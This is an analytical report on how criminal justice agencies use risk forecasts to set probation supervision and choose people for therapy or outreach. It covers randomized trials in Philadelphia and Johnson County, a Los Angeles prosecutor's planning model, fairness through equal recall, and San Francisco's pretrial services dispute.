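New York City had tried light supervision before Philadelphia. Low-risk probationers checked in once a month at a machine like an ATM, which took about four minutes, and their arrests declined. But New York had no comparison group, so arrests might have declined anyway. Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, argue that a good risk score can't show the effect of light supervision either, because it only predicts who is unlikely to commit a crime.

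In October 2007, researchers in Philadelphia began what they believe was the first randomized trial of lighter probation at any risk level. They used an earlier model to choose participants. Because that model forecast only serious crime, "low-risk" included people likely to commit minor offenses. On average, the 1,559 participants were about 41 years old and had 21 past charges. Two thirds had been in the local jail.

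The department assigned 800 of them to two officers, with a target of 400 clients each. These clients had an office visit every six months and a phone call halfway between visits. The other 759 stayed in ordinary supervision, and their officers didn't know these clients were in a trial.

The result was hard to predict. Fewer visits might weaken the threat of punishment. But the visits themselves could do harm, because people might lose a day's work and wait for hours among others on probation, all for a short talk with an officer.

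| Within a year | Lighter supervision | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Serious charge | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Violent charge | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Time in local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. The difference in serious charges comes closest, since a gap that large would appear about 7 percent of the time if lighter supervision had no effect. For new charges of any kind, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2.6 percentage points under lighter supervision to a rise of about 4.6.

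Barabas and colleagues' 2018 proposal wrongly cites this trial as evidence that light supervision was "more effective than high-intensity law-enforcement supervision" at reducing new crime. The trial found only that the lighter group offended no more than the comparison group. The comparison group was not supervised intensively either. Officers saw its members 4.5 times a year, instead of the 12 that policy required, and saw the lighter group 2.4 times. The proposal's larger argument for running trials doesn't depend on this mistake, but the trial doesn't support the expectation that lighter probation will reduce crime.

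The trial does support lighter supervision as a way to save money. With the caseloads officers had in practice, supervising 1,000 low-risk people would take about three officers under the lighter rules and more than seven under the ordinary ones. The department began sorting its whole caseload by risk only after it saw these results.

The evidence has limits. The department moved about 18 percent of the lighter group back to ordinary supervision after finding them ineligible, for instance because a court had ordered drug treatment. That would dilute any effect, good or bad. Only two officers ran the lighter program, and everyone in it had already spent some time under ordinary supervision. The trial also can't show what would happen if an agency cut visits from 12 a year to 2.

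Lighter supervision may also help by giving people fewer rules to break. *Does Reducing Supervision for Low-risk Probationers Jeopardize Community Safety?*, a study in the federal courts' journal *Federal Probation*, found that courts were less likely to revoke the probation of low-risk people if they were on low-risk caseloads rather than regular ones. In Philadelphia, the small difference in jail stays points in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

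### Weekly visits for high-risk men

The department wanted its freed-up officers to supervise high-risk people more closely. Barnes and colleagues had warned that this needed its own trial, which Hyatt and Barnes (2015) report in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*. Starting in 2010, they randomly assigned 832 men whom the forecast rated high-risk, 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary supervision, and followed them for a year.

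CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates programs by the evidence for them, describes the intensive version. The men reported to the office every week and took a drug test every month. Officers were meant to pursue every rule violation and to have no more than 50 clients each, so that they had time for monthly home visits.

| Within a year | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision |
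|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Hearing for a technical violation | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| Time in local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% |

A technical violation means breaking a condition of probation without committing a new crime. For every 100 men, intensive supervision put about 12 more in jail and produced no measurable reduction in new charges. The true effect on new charges could be anywhere from a reduction of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 6.

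Closer supervision can hide a real reduction in crime by exposing more of the crimes that remain. Hyatt and Barnes thought it might also bring charges sooner, but the time to the first new charge was nearly identical in the two groups. Jail time biases the comparison in the other direction, because the men in the intensive group were more likely to be jailed and had less opportunity to commit crimes there.

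Part of the increase in absconding may come from the way the department counted it. According to CrimeSolutions, officers could treat someone as a possible absconder after two missed appointments in a row. A man who reports weekly can reach that point in two weeks, while a man who reports monthly needs two months. The jail figures are harder to attribute to counting, and they matter more for the men involved.

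The result also suggests that the 2.6 ratio was too high. Failing to flag a future robber matters only if close supervision would have prevented the robbery. If close supervision prevented a fifth of serious crimes, each missed person would count a fifth as much, the ratio would fall to about 0.5, and close supervision would make sense only for people with at least about a two-in-three chance of a serious charge. In the 2001 data, the high-risk group's chance was about one in five. If close supervision prevents no serious crimes, as the trial's best estimate suggests, no forecast could justify it.

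Jailing men for missed appointments also tends to raise their later risk forecasts, since the 2011 model relies heavily on past jail stays. The effect on the men in this trial was probably modest, because more than nine in ten had been incarcerated before, and each stay adds less to the forecast than the one before.

### Therapy on top of supervision

Hyatt and Barnes suggested that agencies put the effort into treatment instead, and named cognitive-behavioral therapy as one of the most promising options. The department tried it in a program called Choosing to Think, Thinking to Choose. *Even a Little Bit Helps*, by Barnes, Hyatt and Sherman, describes a randomized trial of the program with 904 high-risk people. All were under the same intensive supervision, and 457 were also assigned to 14 weeks of classes.

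A year later, the people assigned to therapy were significantly less likely to have offended again. The reduction was mostly in nonviolent offenses. The comparison included everyone the department sent to the classes, even people who never went, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger. *A Bayesian Analysis of a Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Intervention for High-Risk People* (2023) reanalyzed the trial's data with different statistical methods and also concluded that therapy reduced the share of people with new charges. This is a check on the statistics, but it doesn't show that the program would work elsewhere.

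CrimeSolutions nevertheless rates the program "Ineffective", because it found no significant difference for any individual type of offense. This seems too harsh, since a modest reduction in all offenses can easily lose statistical significance when researchers split it into drug, property and violent crimes, with too few cases in each category. But the department had chosen these people because the model forecast that they would commit serious crimes, most of them violent, and there is little sign that therapy prevented those.

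That mismatch affects who should get the classes. Among the 2001 cases, the high-risk and moderate-risk groups were about equally likely to face a new charge of some kind within eight years, and more than 80 percent of each group did. If therapy mainly prevents nonviolent offenses, moderate-risk people might benefit as much as high-risk people. The high-risk group still averaged 55 percent more charges per person, which is some reason to prefer it.

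Nobody in the therapy trial got therapy with ordinary supervision, so we can't tell from it how well the classes would work without weekly appointments. Therapy with ordinary supervision may be the better combination, since it would cost less and the weekly appointments put more men in jail without any visible reduction in crime. The therapy trial's comparison group had 447 people, the same number as the intensive group in the earlier trial. If they were the same people, the two trials are not fully independent, and unusually bad results in that group by chance would have made therapy look better and intensive supervision look worse.

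### Whether higher-risk people should come first

The department used one kind of forecast for all three decisions. Officials often apply the risk principle, which gives priority to higher-risk people, to both services and supervision. A policy guide from the Wisconsin Department of Justice recommends giving higher-risk people most services and more intensive supervision, in plea negotiations and sentencing as well as probation. In Philadelphia, though, high-risk people did better with a service and worse with more supervision.

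The evidence for the principle is strongest on services. *A Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of an Intensive Rehabilitation Supervision Program* summarizes a 1990 review by Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, who found that intensive services reduced reoffending among higher-risk people but had no effect, or a harmful one, on low-risk people. The Wisconsin guide attributes the harm to programs that mix low-risk people with higher-risk ones and disrupt the jobs and family ties that kept the low-risk people out of trouble. Andrews and colleagues reserved judgment on the highest-risk people because they had too few good studies. Philadelphia's high-risk group, about 15 percent of its cases, may be close to that category.

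The evidence that intensive supervision harms low-risk people is weaker than officials often assume. Barnes and colleagues describe a 1986 study in Georgia that is sometimes cited for this claim. In that study, 42 percent of low-risk people under intensive supervision were arrested again, compared with 27 percent of similar people on regular probation, but the 42 percent was 5 people out of 12. The highest-risk group did better under intensive supervision.

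A later analysis of 1,100 people across the United States also found fewer arrests among high-risk people who had more contact with their officers. This conflicts with the Philadelphia trial, which deserves more weight because it assigned people at random. Without random assignment, people who keep their appointments have more contacts, and they might have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Other reviewers doubt that supervision works for anyone, and some doubt that services do either. NCJA's *Probation supervision doesn't cut recidivism, must be improved*, a news summary, reports that more intensive supervision does not reduce reoffending. It also reports that research on community support programs, such as intensive case management and payments that encourage people to stay in drug treatment, has typically found little effect. If a service has no effect, giving it to high-risk people instead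 of low-risk people will not reduce crime.

The economist Jennifer Doleac goes further in an article from the John Howard Society, a Canadian charity that works with people in the justice system. She argues that agencies could reduce supervision for low-risk and high-risk people alike and spend the money on drug treatment or cognitive therapy. Philadelphia's results fit that proposal fairly well, though they don't test it. High-risk men on ordinary supervision did no worse than those with weekly visits, but nobody has compared them with high-risk men who had only two visits a year.

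None of the Philadelphia trials tests the risk principle directly, because each included people at only one level of risk. To learn which group should get priority for therapy, the department would have to offer the same classes by lottery to both moderate-risk and high-risk people and compare the effects. It already forecasts the risk of every new case, so it can identify both groups.

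## Outreach lists in Johnson County and Los Angeles

In 2019 the mental health center in Johnson County, Kansas, began offering the same outreach to people at high, middle and low risk of returning to jail, with a random comparison group at each level. Philadelphia has not compared risk levels this way. The outreach was voluntary, so people could hang up on the caller without breaking a rule. Prosecutors in Los Angeles planned to use a similar forecast to prepare social service plans in advance for people likely to come back on minor charges.

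### How Johnson County built its list

Johnson County is a well-off suburban county of about 600,000 people next to Kansas City. Its agencies often dealt with the same people without knowing it. According to Policy Research Associates, which publishes on mental health and criminal justice, the county joined its jail and court database to other agencies' records in 2008. In 2016 it asked data scientists at the University of Chicago to forecast who would return to jail. Bauman (2017), who worked on the first version of the forecast, hoped linked records would let a second ambulance crew recognize a pattern the first crew couldn't have seen.

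*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the trial that followed. Every month, county staff matched names, birth dates and Social Security numbers across the records of the jail, the ambulance service, the health department, the mental health center and the police in the two largest cities, Olathe and Overland Park. They removed the identifying details before sending the data to the researchers. By January 2021 the data covered 9.5 million events and nearly 1.5 million people, many of whom had never lived in the county.

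The model forecasts whether someone released from the county jail in the past three years will be booked there again within a year. A booking counts if it follows a new arrest or a warrant, including a bench warrant for a missed hearing, but not if the person is returning to serve a sentence. Like Philadelphia's model, it is a random forest. The researchers chose it by building models with only the data available as of various past months and checking their forecasts against the following year.

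In the last of these tests, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores went back to jail within a year, nearly five times the rate for the whole group. The researchers also ranked people by how many times they had been booked in the past year. The model did 12 percent better than this ranking, so the ranking would have found about 73 people who went back. The number of recent bookings alone could therefore provide most of the model's accuracy.

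At any time, about 27,000 people had left the jail within the past three years and weren't back in it. The county narrowed this group to the roughly 8,000 county residents with a recorded sign of a mental health or substance use problem, such as a past contact with the center, an answer on a jail questionnaire, or a note by an ambulance crew.

### Who got a call

The center's Mobile Crisis Response Team, which sends mental health workers out to people in difficulty, had time to try to reach 100 more people a month. The researchers didn't know which 100 to suggest, because they suspected that people at the highest risk might need more than the team could offer and that people at moderate risk might benefit more from a call. So they designed the trial to learn whether the outreach worked and where in the risk ranking it worked best.

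The researchers randomly assigned each of the 8,000 people to an outreach half or a comparison half, and did the same with newcomers as they appeared in the data. Each month the model scored everyone, and they drew 100 people from the outreach half.

| Tier | Whom the researchers drew from | People a month |
|---|---|---|
| High | The 50 highest scores in the outreach half | 40 |
| Middle | The middle fifth of scores | 40 |
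| Low | The bottom two fifths of scores | 20 |

They drew a matching 100 people from the comparison half, whom the team did not contact for the trial. People in both halves could still get help through the center's existing programs. The team's staff didn't know anyone's tier or rank, so they had no reason to try harder with some people than others. They phoned first and, if that failed, knocked on the door.

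The researchers estimated the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being put on the list whether or not anyone answered. The county needed this estimate because staff spend time on wrong numbers too. It also doesn't require knowing whether people got the voicemails or door hangers that staff left, which the records don't show.

The high tier covers only about the top 1 percent of scores, or 50 people out of about 4,000 in each half. The researchers had to go further down as the months passed because nobody could be on more than two lists in a year. They sampled almost nobody between this tier and the middle fifth of scores, which left out more than 2,000 of the 8,000 people. If a phone call helps most at a risk of, say, 30 percent, the trial could easily have missed the benefit.

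### What the outreach changed

In the high tier's comparison group, 51 percent of people went back to jail within a year. That is well below the 82 percent in the historical test, probably in part because the pandemic later reduced bookings, but still far above the rates in the other two tiers.

The table gives the results for the high tier.

| Within a year | Without outreach | Change with outreach | Plausible range of the change | Probability by chance |
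|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the center's services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.2% |
| Entered one of its programs | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 | 10% |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 | 37% |
| Arrest | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 | 10% |
| Jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 | 41% |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 | 8% |

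People on the list were about two thirds more likely to use the center than people in the comparison group, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences were all in the direction the county hoped for, but the true effect could be zero for any of them.

The arrest figures cover only Olathe and Overland Park, which have 54 percent of the county's population. They include people whom police released with a notice to appear in court. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that these milder cases may be easier to prevent than bookings. They also note that many bookings were for missed hearings. A counselor's call may do little to prevent those, but a text message the day before court might have prevented some.

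In the two lower tiers, people on the list also used the center's services more than the comparison group, but the increase was smaller. Ambulance calls fell by about 3 points in the middle tier. The other effects were small and went in both directions.

The researchers had expected the opposite, and the result is some evidence for putting the highest-risk people first. But people in the lower tiers seldom went back to jail, so the outreach had few bookings to prevent. Even if it had cut their bookings by the same proportion as in the high tier, the difference would have been too small for a trial of this size to detect. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that outreach connects the riskiest people with care than that it does nothing for people at moderate risk.

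### How much weight the trial can bear

The paper gives the trial's sample size as 3,221 people in the text, with 1,009 in the high tier, but its table of sample sizes adds up to 1,523, with 508 in the high tier. The results are almost certainly based on the smaller sample. The nine monthly lists between May 2019 and January 2020 had 200 people each, counting both halves, so they could include at most 1,800 people. The reported standard error for bookings, about 4.5 percentage points, also fits a high tier of 508 people. With 1,009, it would be closer to 3.

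With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only a drop in bookings of about 12 or 13 percentage points or more, a quarter of the comparison group's rate. Hardly anyone would expect a phone call and a home visit to have that large an effect, so the weak result for bookings doesn't show that the outreach failed. But the researchers' description of the criminal justice results as "a consistent story" somewhat overstates the evidence, because the three outcomes aren't independent: a person who avoids an arrest will often avoid a booking and a jail stay as well.

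The estimates for arrests and jail days also look too large for the center's services alone to explain. Of every 100 people on the high-risk list, about 11 used the services because of the outreach. If those 11 resembled the rest of the group, only two or three of them would have been arrested without help, so the services could have prevented at most three arrests, but the estimate is six. They would have spent about 475 days in jail, but the estimated reduction is nearly 1,200 days. The people who accepted help may have been in more trouble than average, or staff may have referred others to clinics whose records the county doesn't have, but chance probably explains much of the gap.

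The design may also have made the outreach group slightly less risky from the start. The researchers left anyone the team had contacted in the past two months off the next list. The trial's own calls took people off the lists in the outreach half, so the researchers had to go further down the ranking there to find new names. That would explain why the high tier has 276 people in the outreach group and 232 in the comparison group. The two groups had similar histories of booking and jail time, and the researchers adjusted for the differences, so any bias is probably small.

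The pandemic began two months after the last list. Monthly jail bookings, steady at around 1,100 until then, fell by about 40 percent on average. Staff also stopped knocking on doors and sent a letter instead. To see how much this mattered, the researchers split the high tier at October 2019, because people who joined before then had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic. Arrests fell by 7.3 points in the earlier group and 3.7 in the later one, and bookings fell by 5.4 and 1.7. Service use rose by about the same amount in both. Rodolfa and colleagues think the pandemic may have limited the effect on crime. That is plausible, but none of the four differences in arrests and bookings is statistically significant, and each group has only about half of an already small sample.

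The county hired nobody for the program, so it took only time that the team would otherwise have spent on other work. Rodolfa and colleagues reasonably conclude that the county should continue the outreach and keep evaluating it. According to Policy Research Associates, the county later began piloting the same approach to find people at risk of overdose or suicide.

### A questionnaire and a phone call

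The county also has an outreach program that needs no forecast. Since November 2016, jail staff have asked people entering the jail eight questions, six about symptoms of serious mental illness and two about past medication and hospital care. Anyone who reports at least two symptoms, or either kind of past care, qualifies for help. In March 2017 the mental health center began phoning county residents who qualified, usually within a day of their release.

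*Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach* (Batistich, Evans and Phillips, 2021) compares how re-booking changed for residents and non-residents leaving the same jail. A third of the people in the sample lived in neighboring counties, so the residency rule made them ineligible for a call. Staff tried to contact 95 percent of eligible residents, reached 45 percent and connected 27 percent to care. The share of people back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more for residents than for non-residents. The difference was similar after a year but was no longer statistically significant. The calls cost about $15 per eligible person.

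The result depends on a baseline of only four months, the time the county had used the questionnaire before the calls began. In those months, residents who qualified were about 7 points more likely than non-residents to return within 60 days, and afterwards the gap disappeared. If residents happened to do unusually badly in those four months, a return to normal would look the same as a successful program. Batistich and colleagues checked this by including everyone who entered the jail from the start of 2016, whatever their answers, and got a smaller estimate of 5.3 points that could be due to chance. However, nothing similar happened among people whose answers didn't qualify them for a call, which is reassuring.

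The researchers published a later version as *Reducing the burden of mental illness on the criminal justice system* (2025). Results for America, a nonprofit that catalogs programs by the strength of their evidence, summarizes the newer result as a 12-point drop in recidivism within 180 days. It estimates the full cost at about $278 a case, including the treatment that follows the call.

The questionnaire and the forecast probably pick many of the same people at about the same time, since more than 80 percent of the 100 people with the highest scores had left jail within the past 60 days. Still, the forecast seems to find some people whom the calls miss. Of the 100 people who ranked highest in January 2019, only 10 had any contact with the center in the following month. People in both halves of the trial could still get the ordinary calls, so the 10.8-point increase in service use is the effect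 of adding the list to those calls.

Nobody has directly compared the two ways of choosing people. A county without linked records or data scientists could start with the eight questions and phone calls, and rank people by recent bookings if it had more names than staff could call.

### Plans prepared in advance in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanors and sees many of the same people repeatedly. Its Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit wanted to offer them social services in place of the usual sentence, for example by diverting the case or making treatment part of a plea agreement. But prosecutors had little time, because they must decide quickly after someone is booked and some of the records were on paper. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a plan to prepare individual recommendations before the person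 came back.

Staff could prepare perhaps 150 plans at a time, so the researchers built a model to pick the 150 people most likely to have a new case or jail booking within six months. They considered everyone with more than one earlier case or booking, which was 415,614 people at the start of 2017. In the next six months, 4.4 percent of them had a new case or booking, so 150 people picked at random would have included about seven who did. Of the 150 people the model picked, 109 did, or 73 percent. The researchers then made a forecast for the second half of 2017 before the city sent them the records for that period. This time 104 of the 150 had a new case or booking, or 69 percent.

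The office would use a plan only if the person came back. If the forecast was wrong, staff had wasted some hours, but the person had lost nothing and need never know about the list. The Los Angeles office could also always check whether a forecast was right, because it did not intervene before the person returned. When someone in Johnson County stays out of jail after a call, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the call helped.

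The arrangement also partly answers the objection that arrests measure policing as much as crime. For this purpose the office wanted to know who would be arrested, fairly or not, because that was when a plan would be useful.

A plan can't prevent the return that the model forecasts, but it can affect what happens afterward. The 150 plans are also very few for a city the size of Los Angeles. The list would have covered 0.6 percent of the 18,374 people in the data who came back in the first half of 2017.

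Rodolfa and colleagues stated their assumption that a plan would help the person it was written for, and recommended testing this regularly once the program was running. A plan might not help, because a prosecutor who opens a thick file on someone's past cases might offer treatment or might take a harder line. The researchers also worried that the list could reach the wrong agency, and worked with the office to prevent it. This was a plausible danger in Los Angeles, where the police had their own data-driven list of people, the Chronic Offender Program. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General reviewed that program after the police commission ordered an inquiry in August 2018. The two lists had opposite purposes but would probably have shared some names.

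It isn't clear that prosecutors ever used the model. In January 2020 the office was installing the system and "exploring deploying" it in its daily work. A later paper from the same research group calls the project a deployment but gives no results from its use, and there seems to be no published count of plans written or used. The pandemic began weeks later and may have interfered.

The unit's other programs went ahead. In LA DOOR, outreach workers look for people at elevated risk of a new misdemeanor case, according to *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR*. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office reports that the program has served more than 1,500 people in South and Central Los Angeles since 2017, and that over 60 percent of them completed two months of case management. In June 2021 the office announced that it would divert nonviolent misdemeanors by people who were homeless,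 mentally ill or addicted, according to California Insider's *City Attorney's Office to Divert Some Offenders From Criminal Justice System* (2021). That policy selects people by their circumstances and offense, which a prosecutor can identify without a forecast.

### Fairness when being chosen helps

In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica objected to mistaken high scores, which could lead to people losing their freedom. A mistaken high score on an outreach list leads to an unnecessary phone call, so the people with reason to complain are those who get no call and go back to jail.

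Rodolfa and colleagues therefore judge fairness in both projects by recall, which measures what share of the people who will return are on the list. If a list includes 30 percent of the white people who will return to jail but only 20 percent of the Black people who will, Black people who need help are less likely to get it. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues called equal recall across groups "equality of opportunity".

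For a short list, comparing the share of people missed in each group hides disparities that are clear when comparing recall. In Los Angeles, the list had a recall of 0.81 percent for the group it served best and 0.66 percent for white people. The miss rates, 99.19 and 99.34 percent, look almost identical, although people in the first group were over 20 percent more likely to be reached. Hispanic people were the most clearly underrepresented.

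The gap in Johnson County was bigger. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, simulated a list of 500 people for a four-month period. White people who would return to jail were 50 percent more likely to be on the list than non-white people who would return. They were 40 to 100 percent more likely to be on it than Black people who would return, depending on the period.

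The researchers corrected this by giving each group its own cutoff. They ranked people within each group by score, and used past records to find how far down each ranking the list had to go to include the same share of those who had returned. They then gave each group the resulting number of places on the list in a later period. The table illustrates this method with invented numbers.

| | Will return to jail | Reached with one cutoff | Reached with separate cutoffs |
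|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 300 | 90 (30%) | 78 (26%) |
| Everyone else | 200 | 40 (20%) | 52 (26%) |
| Total | 500 | 130 | 130 |

Suppose half of the people with scores near either cutoff will return. If the county takes 24 white people off the bottom of the list and adds the next 24 people from the other group, it removes 12 people who will return and adds 12 others who will. The list stays the same length and includes just as many people who will return. If only 10 of the 24 people added were going to return, equalizing recall would leave the list with two fewer people who will return.

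In the Johnson County data, separate cutoffs made recall nearly equal for Black and white people without detectably reducing the share of correct forecasts. That share changed by less than 1 percentage point, a difference that chance would produce 84 percent of the time. The researchers got similar results with housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and an American crowdfunding site for teachers. Their explanation is that on a short list, people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to return as people just above it, so swapping them makes little difference.

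The researchers expect the correction to reduce accuracy more when lists are longer or when a model forecasts one group much less accurately than another. That could matter in Johnson County if later trials show that outreach works best for people at moderate risk. The model was about equally accurate for everyone near the top of the ranking, but less accurate for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. The correction worked less reliably for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11 percent of the data. The trial came before the correction, which the researchers planned to add when the county began using the system regularly.

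Equal recall can also preserve an existing disparity. If outreach is equally effective for everyone, reaching the same share of each group reduces each group's returns by the same proportion, and a group that goes to jail 1.6 times as often will still do so. The researchers therefore gave Los Angeles a second option, with recall in proportion to how often each group returned. The list would include 0.66 percent of the white people who returned, 1.04 percent of the Black people and 0.80 percent of the Hispanic people. Under either option, a list of 150 would include about three fewer people who returned than the 109 on the uncorrected list.

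Recall is calculated only among people the county considers for its list. Johnson County's list requires some record of a mental health problem, and people who have had trouble getting care are less likely to have one. A man who has never seen a counselor and denies his symptoms at the jail can't be put on the list or counted as someone it missed. Recall also doesn't measure whom the call helps, so a list could be fair by the standard of equal recall and still bring most of the benefit to one group.

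Some critics object that separate cutoffs treat people with the same risk differently because of their race. Rodolfa and colleagues answer that choosing a fairer but less accurate model does this too, though less visibly, because some people lose places the more accurate model would have given them. The legality of separate cutoffs is also disputed. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city's decision to throw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. Some scholars think the ruling may bar adjusting scores by race after a model has produced them. Others think the city's fault was taking back a benefit people had already earned, which a rule for future lists doesn't do. These arguments predate the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions, which probably makes separate cutoffs harder for a public agency to defend.

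Los Angeles could have equalized recall without taking anyone off the list by preparing 218 plans instead of 150. The office would have needed staff time for 68 more plans and would still have used race to decide who got them.

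## Why courts rarely use scores to allocate help

Staff in Philadelphia and Johnson County used scores to choose people for therapy or outreach, and prosecutors in Los Angeles planned to use one to prepare social services. Of the agencies involved, only Philadelphia's probation department is part of a court system, and its staff, not judges, used the score. Judges have mostly used scores to decide on release, supervision and sentences. The cases best support the explanation that judges seldom control the services.

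### Judges don't control the help

| Place | Who got the score | Who ran the help | How they used the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Mental health center | Mental health center | To choose whom to call |
| Philadelphia | Probation department | Probation department | To choose people for therapy and set levels of supervision |
| Los Angeles | City prosecutors | Prosecutors and outside providers | To prepare plans, though perhaps never in practice |
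| New York City | Nonprofits | Nonprofits, for people judges sent | To keep the highest-risk people out |
| Virginia | Judges | Local agencies, where they existed | To recommend alternatives, which judges gave about half the time |
| Wisconsin | Judges | Corrections department | To set conditions and, in at least one case, to lengthen a prison term |

In both places where staff chose people for therapy or outreach, the agency with the score also ran the service. Johnson County's center could start calling people without a new budget because its own staff made the calls. A judge who sees a high score has to find an opening in a program that someone else runs, and some Virginia judges had no such program nearby. Six places are too few to prove that this difference matters, and New York fits the pattern only partly, since the nonprofits had both the score and the counselors but needed judges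 to send them clients.

A shortage of services can't by itself explain why courts rarely use scores to allocate help. An agency with 100 places and 300 eligible people has more use for a ranking than one that can serve everybody. A shortage makes a score pointless only when a court has no places to give out.

Courts also depend on budgets they don't control to keep a program going. In September 2026, the presiding judge in Alameda County, California, asked the county's supervisors for $3 million to continue a pilot program that supports defendants awaiting trial at home. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Alameda County judge pleads for $3M to continue helping out-of-custody defendants* that the county's chief probation officer wanted to take the program over. In San Francisco, the court itself wanted probation to take over.

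### San Francisco replaces its pretrial service

The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit, has worked with defendants awaiting trial since 1976. It prepared Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for judges, supervised people after release, and connected them to housing, jobs and medical treatment. It won a $744,000 federal grant for case management and supervision of people with high needs and moderate to high risk, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *San Francisco Pretrial Jail Reentry Program* (2023). San Francisco therefore had one organization that both scored defendants and helped them, which most cities lack.

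The nonprofit's funding came through the sheriff, though, and the nonprofit had already nearly lost its role once. According to Mission Local (2019), a 2018 state law gave the work to probation departments, and the nonprofit kept its role only because a state body decided not to send them the money.

On May 28, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that it would move the service to the city's Adult Probation Department. The court said the nonprofit had refused to hand over financial records, which the court had requested after the city controller flagged "serious fiscal or programmatic concerns". It also said some progress reports had described people as breaking their release conditions when they were meeting all of them. The nonprofit's chief executive signed every report, so judges couldn't question the staff who knew the defendant.

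Two weeks later, the San Francisco Superior Court challenged the nonprofit's results in a letter to the city's supervisors, *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026).

| In 2025 | Sheriff's figures | Court's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coming to court | 84% of clients attended | Clients attended 80.0% of court dates |
| Staying out of trouble | 94% faced no new charge or probation or parole violation in court | 69.5% of cases had no new arrest |

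Both sets of figures could be right. Police arrest many people whom prosecutors never charge, so counting arrests gives a worse result than counting charges. The court's records also don't show when a client stopped receiving services, so the court assumed that every client stayed in the program until the case ended. It therefore counted some arrests that came after the nonprofit had finished its work, which made the nonprofit look somewhat worse than it was.

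The court said it counted arrests because of "system limitations", and pointed out that a state pilot of pretrial programs run by probation departments had done the same. Between 61 and 73 percent of people in that pilot had no new arrest. The court's 69.5 percent is within that range, which weakens the sheriff's claim that the nonprofit did much better than probation. But similar results are no reason to switch to probation, especially at a higher price. Mission Local (2026) reported that the nonprofit received $8 million a year and that the probation department's proposal would cost $12.7 million, nearly 60 percent more.

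Neither side's figures show whether the services helped anyone. The pilot ran from 2019 to 2021 in other counties, and its clients may have started with a higher or lower risk of arrest. If San Francisco's clients started with a higher risk, equal arrest rates would mean that the nonprofit had done better. To learn whether the services helped, the city would have needed a comparison group, such as similar defendants released without them.

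The court's complaint about inaccurate reports is more serious, since a wrong report can send someone to jail. The sheriff's office had checked only eight progress reports, for four clients, and found that one report left out some group attendance. Eight reports are far too few to show how often the reports were wrong. The nonprofit told Mission Local that it had answered every data request and that the court had never raised its concerns so urgently.

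The supervisors sided with the nonprofit at first, voting 10 to 0 on June 2 to let the sheriff sign a three-year contract worth up to $22.5 million, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 334-26* (2026). The resolution cited an earlier one, which held that pretrial services should be independent of law enforcement. One practical argument for that independence is that a defendant may be slower to admit a drug problem to a department whose officers might later supervise his sentence.

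The vote didn't save the program. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *S.F.'s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn't ready*, reported on September 23 that the city and the courts had decided to cut the contract, and that the nonprofit had mostly stopped taking new clients before a replacement was ready. A California Supreme Court ruling in April had limited bail for nonviolent offenses, and the city's jail population had fallen to 978 by September 5, according to Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. More defendants were therefore waiting for trial at home as the help available to them shrank. Measuring how many missed hearings or went back to jail as a result will require court records from those months.

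The dispute was about records, reports and control of a contract. Nobody seems to have asked which defendants benefited from the nonprofit's help, although its staff had scored more than 8,000 defendants the year before.

### Judges decide about appearance and danger

A judge at a bail hearing has to consider whether the defendant will come back to court and whether he is a danger to anyone. The defendant's needs matter only if they bear on one of those questions. The San Francisco court, for example, described the purpose of pretrial supervision as promoting public safety and assuring court appearances. A homeless man with no record can have the lowest possible scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and still need a place to sleep, but the judge has little reason at the hearing to find him one.

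This explains why pretrial scores contain so little about need. A different law may not change what officials do, though. Virginia's legislature asked for diversion, but judges rejected about half of the recommendations.

Congress went further in the First Step Act of 2018, which requires the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk and needs, offer programs that address those needs, and reward participants with earlier release. Congress set aside about $409 million for the programs for 2024. Because the Bureau both calculates the score and runs the programs, it doesn't have to rely on other agencies for help, as courts do.

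The risk score is PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It uses 15 facts to estimate a person's chance of being arrested again or returned to federal prison. Four are fixed, such as age at assessment, and 11 can change, such as misconduct in prison and programs completed. Staff use the score to rate each person as minimum, low, medium or high risk. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes how the Bureau of Prisons uses these ratings alongside a separate assessment of 13 needs.

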